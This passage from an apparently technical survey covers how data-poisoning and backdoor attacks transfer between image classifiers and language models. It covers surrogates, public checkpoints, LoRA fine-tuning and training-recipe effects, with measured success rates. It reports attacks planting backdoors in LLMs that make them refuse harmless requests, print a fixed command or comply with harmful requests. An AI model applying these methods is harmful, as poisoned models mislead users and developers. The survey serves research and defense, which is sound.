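More fundamentally, the exact-gradient formula assumes a unique optimum, which neural networks lack. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) instead treats training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the data. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the formula still approximates the effect of a training example over a long training run, even when the loss has many minima. This helps explain why the formula can be useful for deep networks.

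A poisoner may also need to predict how a poison changes the variance of the results between training runs, as well as their average. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found handwritten digits whose removal from the training data greatly changed this variance but hardly changed the average. A poison could similarly make the victim's behavior less predictable without reliably moving it toward the attacker's goal.

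The gradient can also be unreliable. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent (2025)* tested this by training a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with the pixels of 1,000 images unchanged, then shifted by one small step, then by two. If training responded smoothly, the second step would move the weights in roughly the same direction as the first. In standard training setups it often did not, so a gradient that is correct for the original data may point the wrong way after a small change. Widening the network, scaling down its outputs and moving its normalization layers made training smoother but slightly reduced accuracy.

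Modifying the training procedure in this way made poisoning far more effective, and 2.5 percent poisons lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 14 percent. However, the attacker knew the modified procedure, so the result does not show that such poisons would transfer to a victim that uses an ordinary one.

Another response is to stop relying on one fixed surrogate. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning (2026)* describes how poisons for recommender systems overfit the surrogate. It proposes repeatedly searching for the victim model on which the current poisons work worst, then improving the poisons against that model. The attacker still has to choose which models to search, and the poisons transfer less well when the victim's structure is different.

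### Shared features and shortcuts

A competing explanation attributes transfer to what models learn rather than to their gradients. Models trained for the same task often rely on the same patterns in the data. If a poison changes what one of these patterns predicts, it can affect all the models that use the pattern, even if their weights differ. The pattern may be a real feature of the objects or a shortcut that predicts the labels in the training data but not in ordinary use.

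*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer et al., 2025) gives a mathematical version of this idea for test-time attacks. One model computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its vector of internal features. A second model uses the features Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so both models compute the same function and any change to the input changes their outputs equally.

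A change directly to the internal features usually does not transfer. If Q is a random rotation, the share of the effect that carries over is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. This cosine averages zero, and with 512 features its typical size is about 0.035. Gupta and colleagues confirmed the difference on ten ResNet-18s that differed only in random seed. Changes to the images transferred well, but changes to the internal layers mostly did not.

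The victim also receives poisons as inputs, even when the attacker designs them using a surrogate's features. If the poisons in a Bullseye Polytope attack average exactly to the target in the surrogate's features, they still do after every feature vector is multiplied by Q⁻¹. The target therefore stays at the center for a victim whose features are a rotated or stretched version of the surrogate's. The attack has trouble only when the victim's features carry different information.

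For test-time attacks, shared features and gradient alignment are not really rival explanations, because two models that compute the same function have identical input gradients, so R is 1. For poisons to transfer, the models must also respond similarly to retraining. The example of the two threshold classifiers showed that computing the same function does not guarantee this.

Shortcuts could explain some cases where a very simple surrogate works. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) found that linear models could easily fit the noise used in several protective poisons, and that deep networks also learned from artificial noise of this kind. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) used a linear surrogate to add noise to every CIFAR-10 training image, which reduced the accuracy of five deep architectures from around 90 percent to 13–20 percent. Lu and colleagues'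 seemingly opposite result for logistic regression came from an attack that only added 3 percent poisons to a clean dataset, so the victim could still learn the real patterns from the clean data. Liu and colleagues also found that their kind of noise does not substantially reduce accuracy when part of the dataset is left unchanged.

The data may also determine which poisons work, regardless of the surrogate. In the backdoor theory of Flynn and colleagues, the most damaging trigger points in the direction in which the clean data vary least, because the data provide little information there to counteract the trigger. They proved this for squared loss and found the same pattern in experiments with logistic regression and ResNet-18. An attacker with similar data could estimate this direction without knowing the victim's weights. The proof covers two classes with the same bell-shaped spread, so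 it does not show that data alone are enough for other kinds of poisoning.

Similar weights don't seem to be necessary for poisons to transfer between language models either. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) reports an attack that works regardless of which model produced the poisoned data and which model trains on it. Shared starting weights alone would not explain this result.

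## Public pretrained checkpoints as attacker knowledge

Many victims start from a public checkpoint instead of random weights, and an attacker can download the same checkpoint. It includes the architecture and starting weights, and usually the input processing too, such as the expected image size or the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a language model reads. The checkpoint is clean in all the cases below. Tampering with the checkpoint itself is a different attack.

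The attacker still doesn't know the clean data, the training recipe, the seed or the weights of any new layer the victim adds. A study may call this attacker black-box because they never see the victim's finished model, even though they may have nearly everything a white-box attack uses. The checkpoint's usefulness depends on the attack. According to *SAGE*, feature collision requires the victim's pretrained feature extractor, while gradient matching requires only the architecture and the training procedure.

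The poison's success also depends on how far the victim's training moves the weights. Suppose an extractor computes one feature from two pixels, and the checkpoint's weights are (1, 0), so it ignores the second pixel. The target is (2, 1), and the attacker makes a poison at (2, 5), which has the same feature as the target under the checkpoint's weights.

| What the victim does | Final weights | Poison's feature | Target's feature |
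|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the extractor unchanged | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Fine-tunes it a little | (1, 0.1) | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Trains it much longer | (1, 0.5) | 4.5 | 2.5 |

When a linear layer's weights change by ΔW, the gap between a poison p and a target t changes by ΔW(p − t). The attacker can compute p − t exactly but has to guess ΔW.

### Frozen extractor, new last layer

If the victim leaves the extractor unchanged, ΔW is zero, and the attacker can compute the exact features of every poison and of the target, provided the victim processes images the same way the attacker does. Only the last layer is unknown, because it depends on the clean data and the training recipe.

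The last layer is also small enough for the exact-gradient method. With 512 features and ten classes, it has only 5,130 weights.

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much an attacker in this position can reduce a model's overall accuracy. The attacker knows the extractor's weights, the training data and the training procedure. In one setup, the victim takes a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10 without labels and trains the last layer on the same images with labels. In the other, which is closer to common practice, the victim downloads a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trains a last layer for CIFAR-10. Without poisoning, the two models reach 89.7 and 93.0 percent accuracy, respectively.

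Their main method, gradient canceling, works backward from the result. The attacker picks last-layer weights ω that classify badly, then looks for poisons P that minimize

½ ‖∇L(D; ω) + ∇L(P; ω)‖²

where D is the clean data. If this reaches zero, the poisons exactly cancel the pull of the clean data at ω. The loss of a linear last layer is convex, so weights with zero gradient are a point where training can end.

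The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the victim lost when the attacker added 1,500 poisons to the 50,000 clean images.

| Attack | Pretrained on CIFAR-10 | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient canceling, any pixel values | 29.5 | 39.4 |
| Gradient canceling, images kept close to real ones | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Feature matching | 6.3 | 21.5 |
| Feature matching, after the victim removes outliers | No outliers | 7.2 |
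| Poisoned features inserted directly | 36.6 | 43.0 |

The poisons in the first row look like noise, and their values are 100 to 290 times larger than those of normal images, so a simple check would catch them. The last row isn't a realistic attack, since an attacker supplies images and not features, but it indicates that the attacker can work out which features would ruin the classifier but can't find ordinary-looking images that produce them.

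Feature matching is meant to close this gap by computing the harmful features first. For each set of harmful features, the attacker takes the real image with the most similar features and alters it to make the match closer, much as in feature collision. With the ImageNet extractor, about 12 percent of the resulting images had abnormally large values, and most of the damage disappeared when the victim removed those images.

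Other extractors gave similar results. After outlier removal, accuracy fell by 6.3 points with a vision transformer and by 7.1 points with the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. The largest drop, 15.3 points, was on microscope images of lymph node tissue, which look very different from the photographs in ImageNet. Lu and colleagues always gave the attacker the right extractor, so they didn't measure how much a wrong guess would weaken the attack.

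### Adapter fine-tuning

Many people who fine-tune language models train only a small add-on. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the victim keeps each original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

B starts at zero and A at random values, so before the first training step the model behaves exactly like the checkpoint. The attacker can compute the checkpoint's features and gradients but doesn't know A.

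For the first step, this matters less than it might seem. Let G_P and G_T be the gradients of the loss with respect to W on the poisons and on the attacker's goal. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes B by −ηG_P Aᵀ and leaves A alone, because B is still zero. The attacker's loss therefore changes by approximately

−η ⟨G_T Aᵀ, G_P Aᵀ⟩

where the brackets multiply matching entries and add them up. Averaged over the random choice of A, this is proportional to ⟨G_T, G_P⟩, which the attacker can compute from the public file.

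The drift begins at the second step, when A and B start changing together. Common optimizers also rescale each weight's step, which the formula leaves out. The two matrices are thin, which limits how many directions the change can take but not its size.

*Pick Your Poison* tested how well gradients from a single checkpoint predict the result of a whole LoRA run. The victim fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, an open-weight language model, for 50 epochs. The attacker could poison two to five of 800 or 900 candidate examples and had to choose the ones that would best plant a backdoor. The attacker can make this choice with an influence estimate, which predicts a training example's effect without retraining. The study compared one such estimate, TRAK, with the measured effect of adding each candidate alone.

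| Planted behavior | Rank correlation with measured effect | Success of sets chosen by TRAK | Mean success of random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.52 | 37% | 4% |
| Printing a fixed command | 0.23 | 57% | 39% |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | −0.17 | 0% | 28% |

TRAK never ranked the best single example first. It still helped with the first two behaviors, although the comparison is biased in its favor because each TRAK figure is for the best of ten sets. For the third behavior, random choice worked better. *Pick Your Poison* suggests that estimates made at one checkpoint don't capture what happens over many epochs or how examples interact, since the effects of two strong poisons may overlap.

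The attacker did much better by running trials on the public model first. After 1,500 fine-tuning runs, a small text model learned to predict which sets would work, and the sets it found succeeded 72, 92 and 67 percent of the time. This method uses no gradients. The attacker only needs the ability to fine-tune the same base model on similar data and test the result.

### Full fine-tuning

A victim who updates every weight also starts from pretrained weights the attacker knows. If a language model keeps its output layer, the attacker can compute the first gradient of any poison exactly. An image classifier usually gets a new last layer with random weights. Gradients pass through this layer to reach the extractor, so even the first step is partly unknown to the attacker.

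After that, the error grows as the weights change, as in Jian and Yang's preference-data attack. Some attacks still work despite this change. MetaPoison did when the victim fine-tuned a network the attacker also had, but a single feature collision poison did not.

The checkpoint can also help the attacker choose a target. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* defines the poisoning distance of an input x for a wrong label y as

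δ = the smallest η > 0 for which the weights θ − η∇ℓ(x, y) classify x as y

A small δ means that a short step from the current weights can produce the wrong answer. An attacker can compute δ without the training data and without running an attack. The choice of target matters because some targets are much easier to poison than others, as the study's gradient matching tests showed. But the victim models in those tests were trained from scratch, so the results don't show how well a distance computed at a public checkpoint predicts success after fine-tuning.

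Pretraining can also protect the victim. Lu and colleagues tested a protective poison that adds faint noise to every training image so that a model learns the noise instead of the objects. The figures are accuracy losses in percentage points, and those for random weights come from the earlier paper that introduced the noise.

| Victim's training | Pretrained on CIFAR-10 | Pretrained on ImageNet |
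|---|---|---|
| From random weights | 74.8 | 75.5 |
| All weights, from the checkpoint | 26.4 | 29.0 |
| Last layer only, extractor frozen | 7.6 | 7.9 |

The attacker knew the most about the victim with the frozen extractor but damaged it least. A good extractor already picks out real objects, and a victim that freezes it can't learn new features that respond to the noise. This applies to general damage, but a frozen extractor is close to ideal for a targeted attacker, who needs to change only one answer.

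### Long further training

If the victim trains for a long time, the attacker can infer little about the final weights from the checkpoint. The attacker can still compute the initial gradients exactly, but these cover a smaller share of a longer run.

Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, used influence estimates to edit training data under conditions that kept this drift small. They trained a small ResNet on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for ten epochs. The attacker selected the 100 images with the most influence on a chosen test image and altered them slightly to raise the probability of a chosen class. The researchers then returned to the weights from the end of the ninth epoch and repeated only the tenth with the edited images.

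The chosen class became the model's top answer in 37 percent of 2,000 trials, up from 10 percent. The starting figure was 10 percent because each test image had a trial for each of the ten classes. The attack raised the probability of the chosen class every time, but one epoch of training from a late checkpoint is an easy test. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), such edits have less effect on transformers and language models when training is longer. Rosser and colleagues' own language experiments were preliminary, and the method worked best at strengthening behavior that the model had already learned.

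Some attacks target pretraining itself. *Winter Soldier* (2025) applies gradient matching to a public pretrained language model to craft text for another model's pretraining data. The public model is an ordinary surrogate here because the victim doesn't start from its weights.

### When the victim used a different checkpoint

Rosser and colleagues also crafted edits on the ResNet and tested them on a simpler convolutional network, and vice versa. They describe the transfer as weak, though stronger from the simpler network to the ResNet than the reverse. The probability of the chosen class often rose by 0.2 to 0.5, compared with at most 0.1 for random noise in a separate test. But these were the best results for each pair of classes, with three test images per pair.

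*Pick Your Poison* found that poison sets carefully selected on LLaMA-3-8B lost most of their advantage over random sets on other base models. The study compared the best of ten selected sets with the best of ten random sets on nine other models. The best selected set did better on six of the nine models for two of the planted behaviors and on four for the third, often by small margins.

Having the victim's own checkpoint brought no visible benefit for TRAK. *Pick Your Poison* computed TRAK estimates on ten models and tested the set chosen with each model on all ten. The victim's own model did not supply the best set in any of the 30 combinations of victim and planted behavior. If the source model made no difference, the victim's own model would supply the best set about three times by chance. An attacker can't exploit this without knowing which other model to use.

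Some gradient-based attacks are less sensitive than this. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* that fine-tuning poisons guided by one open model's gradients also worked on other model families and sizes. In their tests, the choice of source model changed the harmfulness score by 0.11 to 0.74 on a scale from 1 to 5.

### Hiding the base model

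A victim can keep the base model secret or choose an uncommon one. Either measure helps most against attacks that require knowing the exact feature extractor, such as feature collision on a frozen network.

It does little against poisons made without the victim's weights. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested such poisons on 12 language models from five families. With 10 poisons among 1,000 examples, the attack succeeded more than 70 percent of the time on 11 of the models, each at the setting most favorable to the attack. For images, *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a trigger for clean-label backdoors that the attacker computes from a formula, without a surrogate model or data.

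Withholding a model's weights also protects it less than hiding which model it is. An attacker has to know which model to rehearse on, but can rehearse through a service that fine-tunes the model without revealing its weights or gradients. *Pick Your Poison* repeated its rehearsal method this way on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model. After 200 trial runs, the attacker found a pair of poisons that succeeded 72 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for an average random pair and 46 percent for the best of 200 random pairs.

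How much secrecy is worth depends on the number of plausible base models. If q is the chance that the attacker guesses the right one, s the success rate after a right guess and u the rate after a wrong guess, the overall success rate is

q·s + (1 − q)·u

Suppose s is 80 percent and u is 30 percent. With forty equally common base models, secrecy lowers the attacker's success from 80 to about 31 percent. With four, success falls only to 42.5 percent, and the attacker could avoid guessing by crafting the poisons on all four models together, as Geiping and colleagues did with three architectures. Secrecy can't bring success below u, so it offers little protection against poisons that transfer well.

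A secret base model may also become known. The Llama 3 license, for example, requires companies that offer products built on the model to say so publicly. But a poisoner often has to act before the victim trains, so disclosure after training comes too late to help that attacker. The victim may even choose a checkpoint that didn't exist when the attacker posted the poisons.

The victim can also train the public model on trusted private data before adding any outside data, so that the attacker computes features and gradients at outdated weights. *Pick Your Poison* offers indirect evidence that this could matter. For the behavior where TRAK's choices never worked, a variant that used a checkpoint 20 epochs into fine-tuning found a set with 41 percent success. For refusals, using a checkpoint ten epochs into fine-tuning raised success only from 37 to 41 percent. An outdated checkpoint may therefore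 reduce a gradient-based attacker's success by a lot or very little, and it doesn't affect an attacker whose poisons don't depend on gradients.

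## How the victim's architecture, hyperparameters, augmentation and seeds change success

An attacker who knows the victim's base model still has to guess the training recipe and the seed. Schwarzschild and colleagues built their benchmark to measure how much these details matter for image classifiers. They repeated four published attacks under conditions close to those of the original papers, then changed one condition at a time.

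Two of the attacks, feature collision and Convex Polytope, aim at a single target image, and the other two are backdoors. In the clean-label backdoor, the attacker distorts some images so that their real content is harder to learn from, then adds a small patch and keeps the correct label. In the hidden-trigger backdoor, the attacker makes the internal features of training images resemble those of patched images, without adding a visible patch.

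The original papers tested feature collision and Convex Polytope in 30 and 50 trials per experiment, always on the same pretrained models. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials for most settings, which limits the standard error to at most 5 percentage points. For each trial, they randomly picked one of ten trained copies of the network, a target, a class for the poisons and the images to alter.

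### One change at a time

The four baselines differ, so the columns below don't rank the attacks. For feature collision, the attacker put 50 poisons into CIFAR-10 and the victim trained every layer of a small AlexNet-type network for 20 more epochs. For Convex Polytope, there were five poisons among 500 images, and the victim trained only the last layer of a ResNet-18.

| Change from the baseline | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
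|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Normalization and augmentation, Adam optimizer | 42% | 37% | – | – |
| Normalization and augmentation, SGD optimizer | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 victim | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Feature extractor pretrained on other data | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |
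| Target image mirrored | 7% | 40% | – | – |
| Classes used in the original paper | 80% | 83% | – | – |

Augmentation here means random crops and horizontal flips, and normalization means rescaling pixel values. Both are routine. Schwarzschild and colleagues put Convex Polytope's success rate with augmentation at 19 percent in their text, but their tables list 37 or 12 percent, depending on the optimizer.

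Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradients as they are, while Adam adjusts the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that networks trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison. The two augmentation rows support this for Convex Polytope, but feature collision did slightly better against SGD, by a margin that could be chance.

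The architecture rows help show whether an attack failed because the victim was resistant or because the attacker guessed the wrong architecture. The hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate fell from 69 to 18 percent when the attacker and victim both used a ResNet-18, and to 2 percent when the attacker crafted the poisons on an AlexNet instead. Feature collision succeeded 4 percent of the time in both cases, so the ResNet-18 seems to have been hard to poison whether or not the attacker knew the architecture. The clean-label backdoor scored 86 percent in the unknown-architecture row because its baseline already used different networks for crafting and training.

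In the baselines for feature collision, Convex Polytope and the hidden-trigger backdoor, the victim fine-tuned on images that the network had already seen in pretraining. When Schwarzschild and colleagues pretrained on CIFAR-100, which has different classes, every attack except Convex Polytope became much weaker. The clean-label backdoor's 2 percent success rate is unsurprising because the attack was designed for training from scratch. In an earlier version of their paper, Schwarzschild and colleagues stated that proper transfer learning is less vulnerable. In the final version, they say only that it may be, which fits better with Convex Polytope's 100 percent success rate.

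The attacker sets the limit on how much the pixels can change, and differences in this limit make published results hard to compare. Feature collision originally had no fixed limit, and one of its "clean-label" poisons was an unrecognizable image of a cat. With a limit of 8, feature collision succeeded only 7 percent of the time. Convex Polytope's success rate fell by 8 percentage points when its limit was lowered from 25.5 to 8.

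The success of backdoor attacks also depended on the patch. Enlarging it from 3 by 3 to 8 by 8 pixels raised the hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate from 20 to 69 percent. When Schwarzschild and colleagues gave the clean-label backdoor the hidden-trigger attack's patch, resized to fit, its success rate fell from 86 to 2 percent.

### The same percentage of a larger dataset

Researchers often give the poison budget as a percentage, which suggests that poisoning 1 percent of a small dataset is as effective as poisoning 1 percent of a large one. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this by growing the dataset from 500 to 50,000 images while keeping 1 percent poisoned.

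| Attack | 5 poisons in 500 | 50 in 5,000 | 500 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 46% | 63% | 78% |
| Convex Polytope | 100% | 88% | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 10% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 50% | 53% |

Convex Polytope got worse as the dataset grew, and the others got better. Five patched images may be too few for a network to learn a trigger from scratch. For Convex Polytope, a larger dataset probably contains more clean images close to the target. Aghakhani and colleagues found such images to be the main cause of failure for the related Bullseye Polytope attack. The trends also depended on the rest of the setup. Under the standardized conditions described next, Convex Polytope's success rate rose from 19 percent with 5 poisons to 33 percent with 25, then fell to 4 percent with 500.

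### The standardized scores

To compare attacks fairly, Schwarzschild and colleagues fixed the datasets, the training recipe and the random choice of targets, and limited the change in each pixel value to 8. They also added two newer attacks, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew.

In the transfer learning tests, the victim trains only a new last layer on a frozen feature extractor. For CIFAR-10, the victim trains on 2,500 images, including 25 poisons. The attacker has one extractor, a ResNet-18. The "known" column covers victims with that same extractor, and the "unseen" column averages results for victims with two other architectures. In the from-scratch tests, the attacker can alter 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and 250 of the images in TinyImageNet, a larger set of small photographs in 200 classes.

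| Attack | CIFAR-10, known extractor | CIFAR-10, unseen extractors | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, known extractor | TinyImageNet, unseen extractors | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | 26% | – | – | 32% |
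| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |

(The appendix gives lower transfer learning figures on CIFAR-10 for four of the attacks, such as 24 percent instead of 33 for Convex Polytope against a known extractor.)

The transfer and from-scratch columns aren't directly comparable. The attacker has every weight except those in the last layer when the extractor is known, but none of the final weights when the victim trains from scratch. Bullseye Polytope's 85 percent therefore doesn't make it a stronger attack than Witches' Brew, with 26 percent. When both attacked CIFAR-10 victims trained from scratch, Bullseye Polytope scored 2.3 percent.

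The two from-scratch columns aren't equivalent either. On CIFAR-10, the score is an average over three victim architectures, only one of which the attacker knew. Witches' Brew's scores by architecture matched those Geiping and colleagues reported for a single ResNet-18 surrogate, except on MobileNetV2, where it scored 25 percent instead of 36. On TinyImageNet, the attacker always knew the architecture. There were only 25 trials, so the difference between Bullseye Polytope's 44 percent and Witches' Brew's 32 could be due to chance.

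More poisons helped much less against unseen extractors than against known ones, unless the attacker used an ensemble. With 250 poisons, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 transfer set, feature collision succeeded 93 percent of the time against the known extractor and 17 percent against unseen ones. When the attacker crafted the same number of poisons on several architectures, its success rates were 79 and 69 percent. Convex Polytope improved from 5 to 37 percent against unseen extractors. But few attackers could place that many images. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that no source supplied more than 14 of the first 100 Google Images results for any CIFAR-10 class.

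### How augmentation interferes

An optimized poison often depends on a precise pattern of small pixel changes. Suppose a network feature adds the first and third pixels in a row of four and subtracts the second and fourth. The attacker changes the pixels by +8, −8, +8 and −8, which raises the feature by 32. If the victim flips the image horizontally, the changes become −8, +8, −8 and +8, which lowers the feature by 32. Flipping the image half the time therefore cancels the effect on average.

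An attacker who expects the flips can look for changes that work whether or not an image is flipped, because a real network has many features to choose from. The *Witches' Brew* tests are consistent with this. Ignoring crops and flips reduced the attacker's successes by two thirds, and simulating them recovered most of the loss.

In the benchmark's tests of feature collision and Convex Polytope, a wrong guess by the attacker is a less likely explanation. Schwarzschild and colleagues added the augmentation to pretraining, so the attacker appears to have crafted the poisons on a network that was also pretrained with it. Without augmentation, the ResNet-18s fitted all their training images but classified only 87 percent of new images correctly, compared with 95 percent with augmentation. A network that generalizes better may leave less room for a few poisons to change how it classifies one target.

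Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested stronger forms of augmentation as a defense:

- **Mixup** blends two images and their labels in the same proportions.
- **Cutout** blacks out a random rectangle.
- **CutMix** fills the rectangle with part of another image and mixes the labels by area.
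- **MaxUp** makes several augmented versions of each image and trains on the one the model handles worst.

Training on blends of images was expected to smooth the boundary between classes. A targeted attack relies on the network forming a small, irregular region around the target, and this training makes such a region harder to maintain.

One experiment used Witches' Brew against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, with 1 percent of CIFAR-10 poisoned and pixel changes of up to 16. An unprepared attacker crafted the poisons on a network trained with ordinary crops and flips, while a prepared attacker used the victim's own augmentation.

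| Victim's training | Unprepared attacker | Prepared attacker | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| Noise added to gradients (stronger setting) | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

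Augmentation lost much of its protective effect when the attacker knew about it. Mixup cut the success rate by 45 points against an attacker who didn't know about it, but by only 18 against one who did. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that mixup is easier to plan for because the whole perturbation is still present in the blend, while an attacker can't know where CutMix will cut. The title's claim of no accuracy tradeoff holds for mixup and CutMix, which lowered accuracy by about half a point. Only MaxUp still worked well against an attacker who knew about it, and it lowered accuracy by 6 points.

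These are averages over 20 runs, so the standard error can be as high as 11 points. CutMix probably didn't help the prepared attacker less than the unprepared one for any deeper reason. (A few entries, such as 81.25 percent for cutout, can't come from exactly 20 yes-or-no runs, so the number of runs must have varied.)

The ranking changed against a visible trigger. Borgnia and colleagues put a 4-by-4 patch on every training image of one class. The backdoor succeeded every time with ordinary training, and also with mixup, because a blended patch still appears with the same label. CutMix, which often cuts the patch apart, lowered the success rate to 36 percent. It also raised clean accuracy from 85 to 94 percent, mainly by repairing damage from the attack, which had made the network rely on the patch to recognize that class. When only a tenth of the class carried the patch, accuracy was 94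 percent without CutMix and 95 percent with it.

### Optimizer, learning rate and batch size

The victim's optimizer can change whether a poison helps the attacker. Suppose the attacker's loss has the gradient (1, 2) and a poison has the gradient (10, −1). Under SGD, a step on the poison lowers the attacker's loss in proportion to the dot product, 1 × 10 + 2 × (−1) = 8. Adam's first step keeps only the sign of each number, which turns the poison's gradient into (1, −1). The dot product becomes 1 − 2 = −1, so the poison raises the attacker's loss. An attacker who has checked gradient alignment for SGD therefore can't assume the result holds for Adam.

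Some poisons are much less sensitive to this choice. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on several kinds of protective poison with nine combinations of optimizer and learning-rate schedule. When a simple formula generated the noise, the victim's accuracy was always close to 12 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Noise optimized to make the training images too easy to learn left an average accuracy of 23 percent, with a standard deviation of 7 points. For random noise, the average was 33 percent and the standard deviation 31 points, so at least one combination must have left accuracy well above 50 percent.

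Batch size matters because the victim averages the gradients in each batch, which scales each poison's gradient by 1/B in a batch of B examples. With plain gradient descent and learning rate η, one pass over k poisons moves the weights by roughly ηk/B times a typical poison gradient. Raising the batch size from 1 to 32 makes this movement 32 times smaller unless the victim also raises the learning rate.

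*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) found that batch size had a large effect on backdoor success in models that describe program code. With 0.1 percent of the training data poisoned, average success fell from over 80 percent at batch size 1 to under 5 percent at batch size 32. Many earlier studies of such backdoors used one fixed batch size or did not state it.

The formula also predicts that poisons work better with a higher learning rate or more passes over the data, at least while the changes are small. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), an attack on reasoning models, success rose with the number of epochs. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes 72 language models trained on poisons from a single set, with two learning rates, two poison budgets and two seeds. In that experiment, the learning rate determined whether the attack succeeded, even though the two rates differed only by a factor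 of two.

### Triggers on unfamiliar models

The most fragile attacks in the benchmark were those that match the features of one network. Backdoors that combine a plain pattern with a wrong label usually still work when the victim uses a different model. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested one on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, and it succeeded at least 96.7 percent of the time on every classifier. On the digits, it succeeded every time against a random forest, a type of model that the transferred poisons of Demontis and colleagues barely affected.

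Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, use a white square as the trigger, with several target classes. For example, the victim model might classify triggered cats and dogs as trucks, and triggered images of other classes as something else. The attacker trains a surrogate to find and group classes that look alike, then assigns each group a target class that looks very different.

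The surrogate could be a ResNet-18, VGG16 or MobileNetV2, trained with SGD or Adam, while the victim's recipe stayed the same. With five target classes and 0.2 percent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack's success rate was 73.0 percent with a matching surrogate and 69.7–74.5 percent with the others. With 1 percent poisoned, the rates were 87.7 percent and 86.2–87.2 percent. Using a surrogate still helped, since randomly assigned target classes gave only 50.7 percent with 0.2 percent poisoned.

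The choice of surrogate probably mattered so little because the attacker uses it only to estimate roughly which classes are similar. Almost any trained network represents cats as more similar to dogs than to trucks. However, Wang and colleagues didn't vary the victim's training recipe in this test, so it provides little evidence about how other victims would respond.

The number of poisons that even a simple trigger needs varies between setups. Wang and colleagues reached 87.8 percent success with a white square and a single target class after poisoning 0.2 percent of CIFAR-10. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2025) lists 7 percent as the minimum poisoning rate for BadNets, the same basic attack, to exceed 90 percent success. Differences in the patch or the recipe probably account for much of this gap.

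Recent studies have also tested vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them all with each other instead of scanning the image with small filters. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports that the BadNets attack failed on two small vision transformers when the researchers fine-tuned a clean pretrained model with 1 percent of the data poisoned. They raised the share to 10 percent.

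In *IU*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a ResNet-18 to compute a faint trigger for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They relabeled the poisoned images and then trained three kinds of victim model.

| Share of images poisoned | ResNet-18 victim | ResNet-50 victim | Vision transformer victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% (2 per class) | 72% | 79% | 5% |
| 0.39% (5 per class) | 86% | 91% | 58% |
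| 0.62% (8 per class) | 94% | 94% | 75% |

The larger ResNet was slightly easier to attack than the one the attacker had used. The attack worked less well on the transformer, which Lin and colleagues attribute to differences in how transformers and ResNets represent images. The transformer was also less accurate on clean images (about 61 percent, compared with 70 and 75 percent for the ResNets), so it may have been slower to learn from any rare pattern. Adding a few more poisons made up for most of the difference in attack success.

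Feng and colleagues had more success on transformers with far fewer poisons. Their attacker optimizes a single faint trigger on a surrogate until all images that carry it have similar internal features. The triggered images then also cluster together in the victim's features, so a handful of poisons is enough to give them all the same label. With a ResNet-34 as the surrogate and only 0.01 percent of the data poisoned (five images for CIFAR-10), the attack succeeded 87–99.6 percent of the time on three transformer designs, even when the attacker also lacked the victim's data. When the attacker knew the architecture and had similar data, it succeeded 94–100 percent of the time.

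So an optimized trigger isn't necessarily fragile. Lin and colleagues' victim had to learn 1,000 different triggers from as few as two examples each, while Feng and colleagues' victim had to learn only one.
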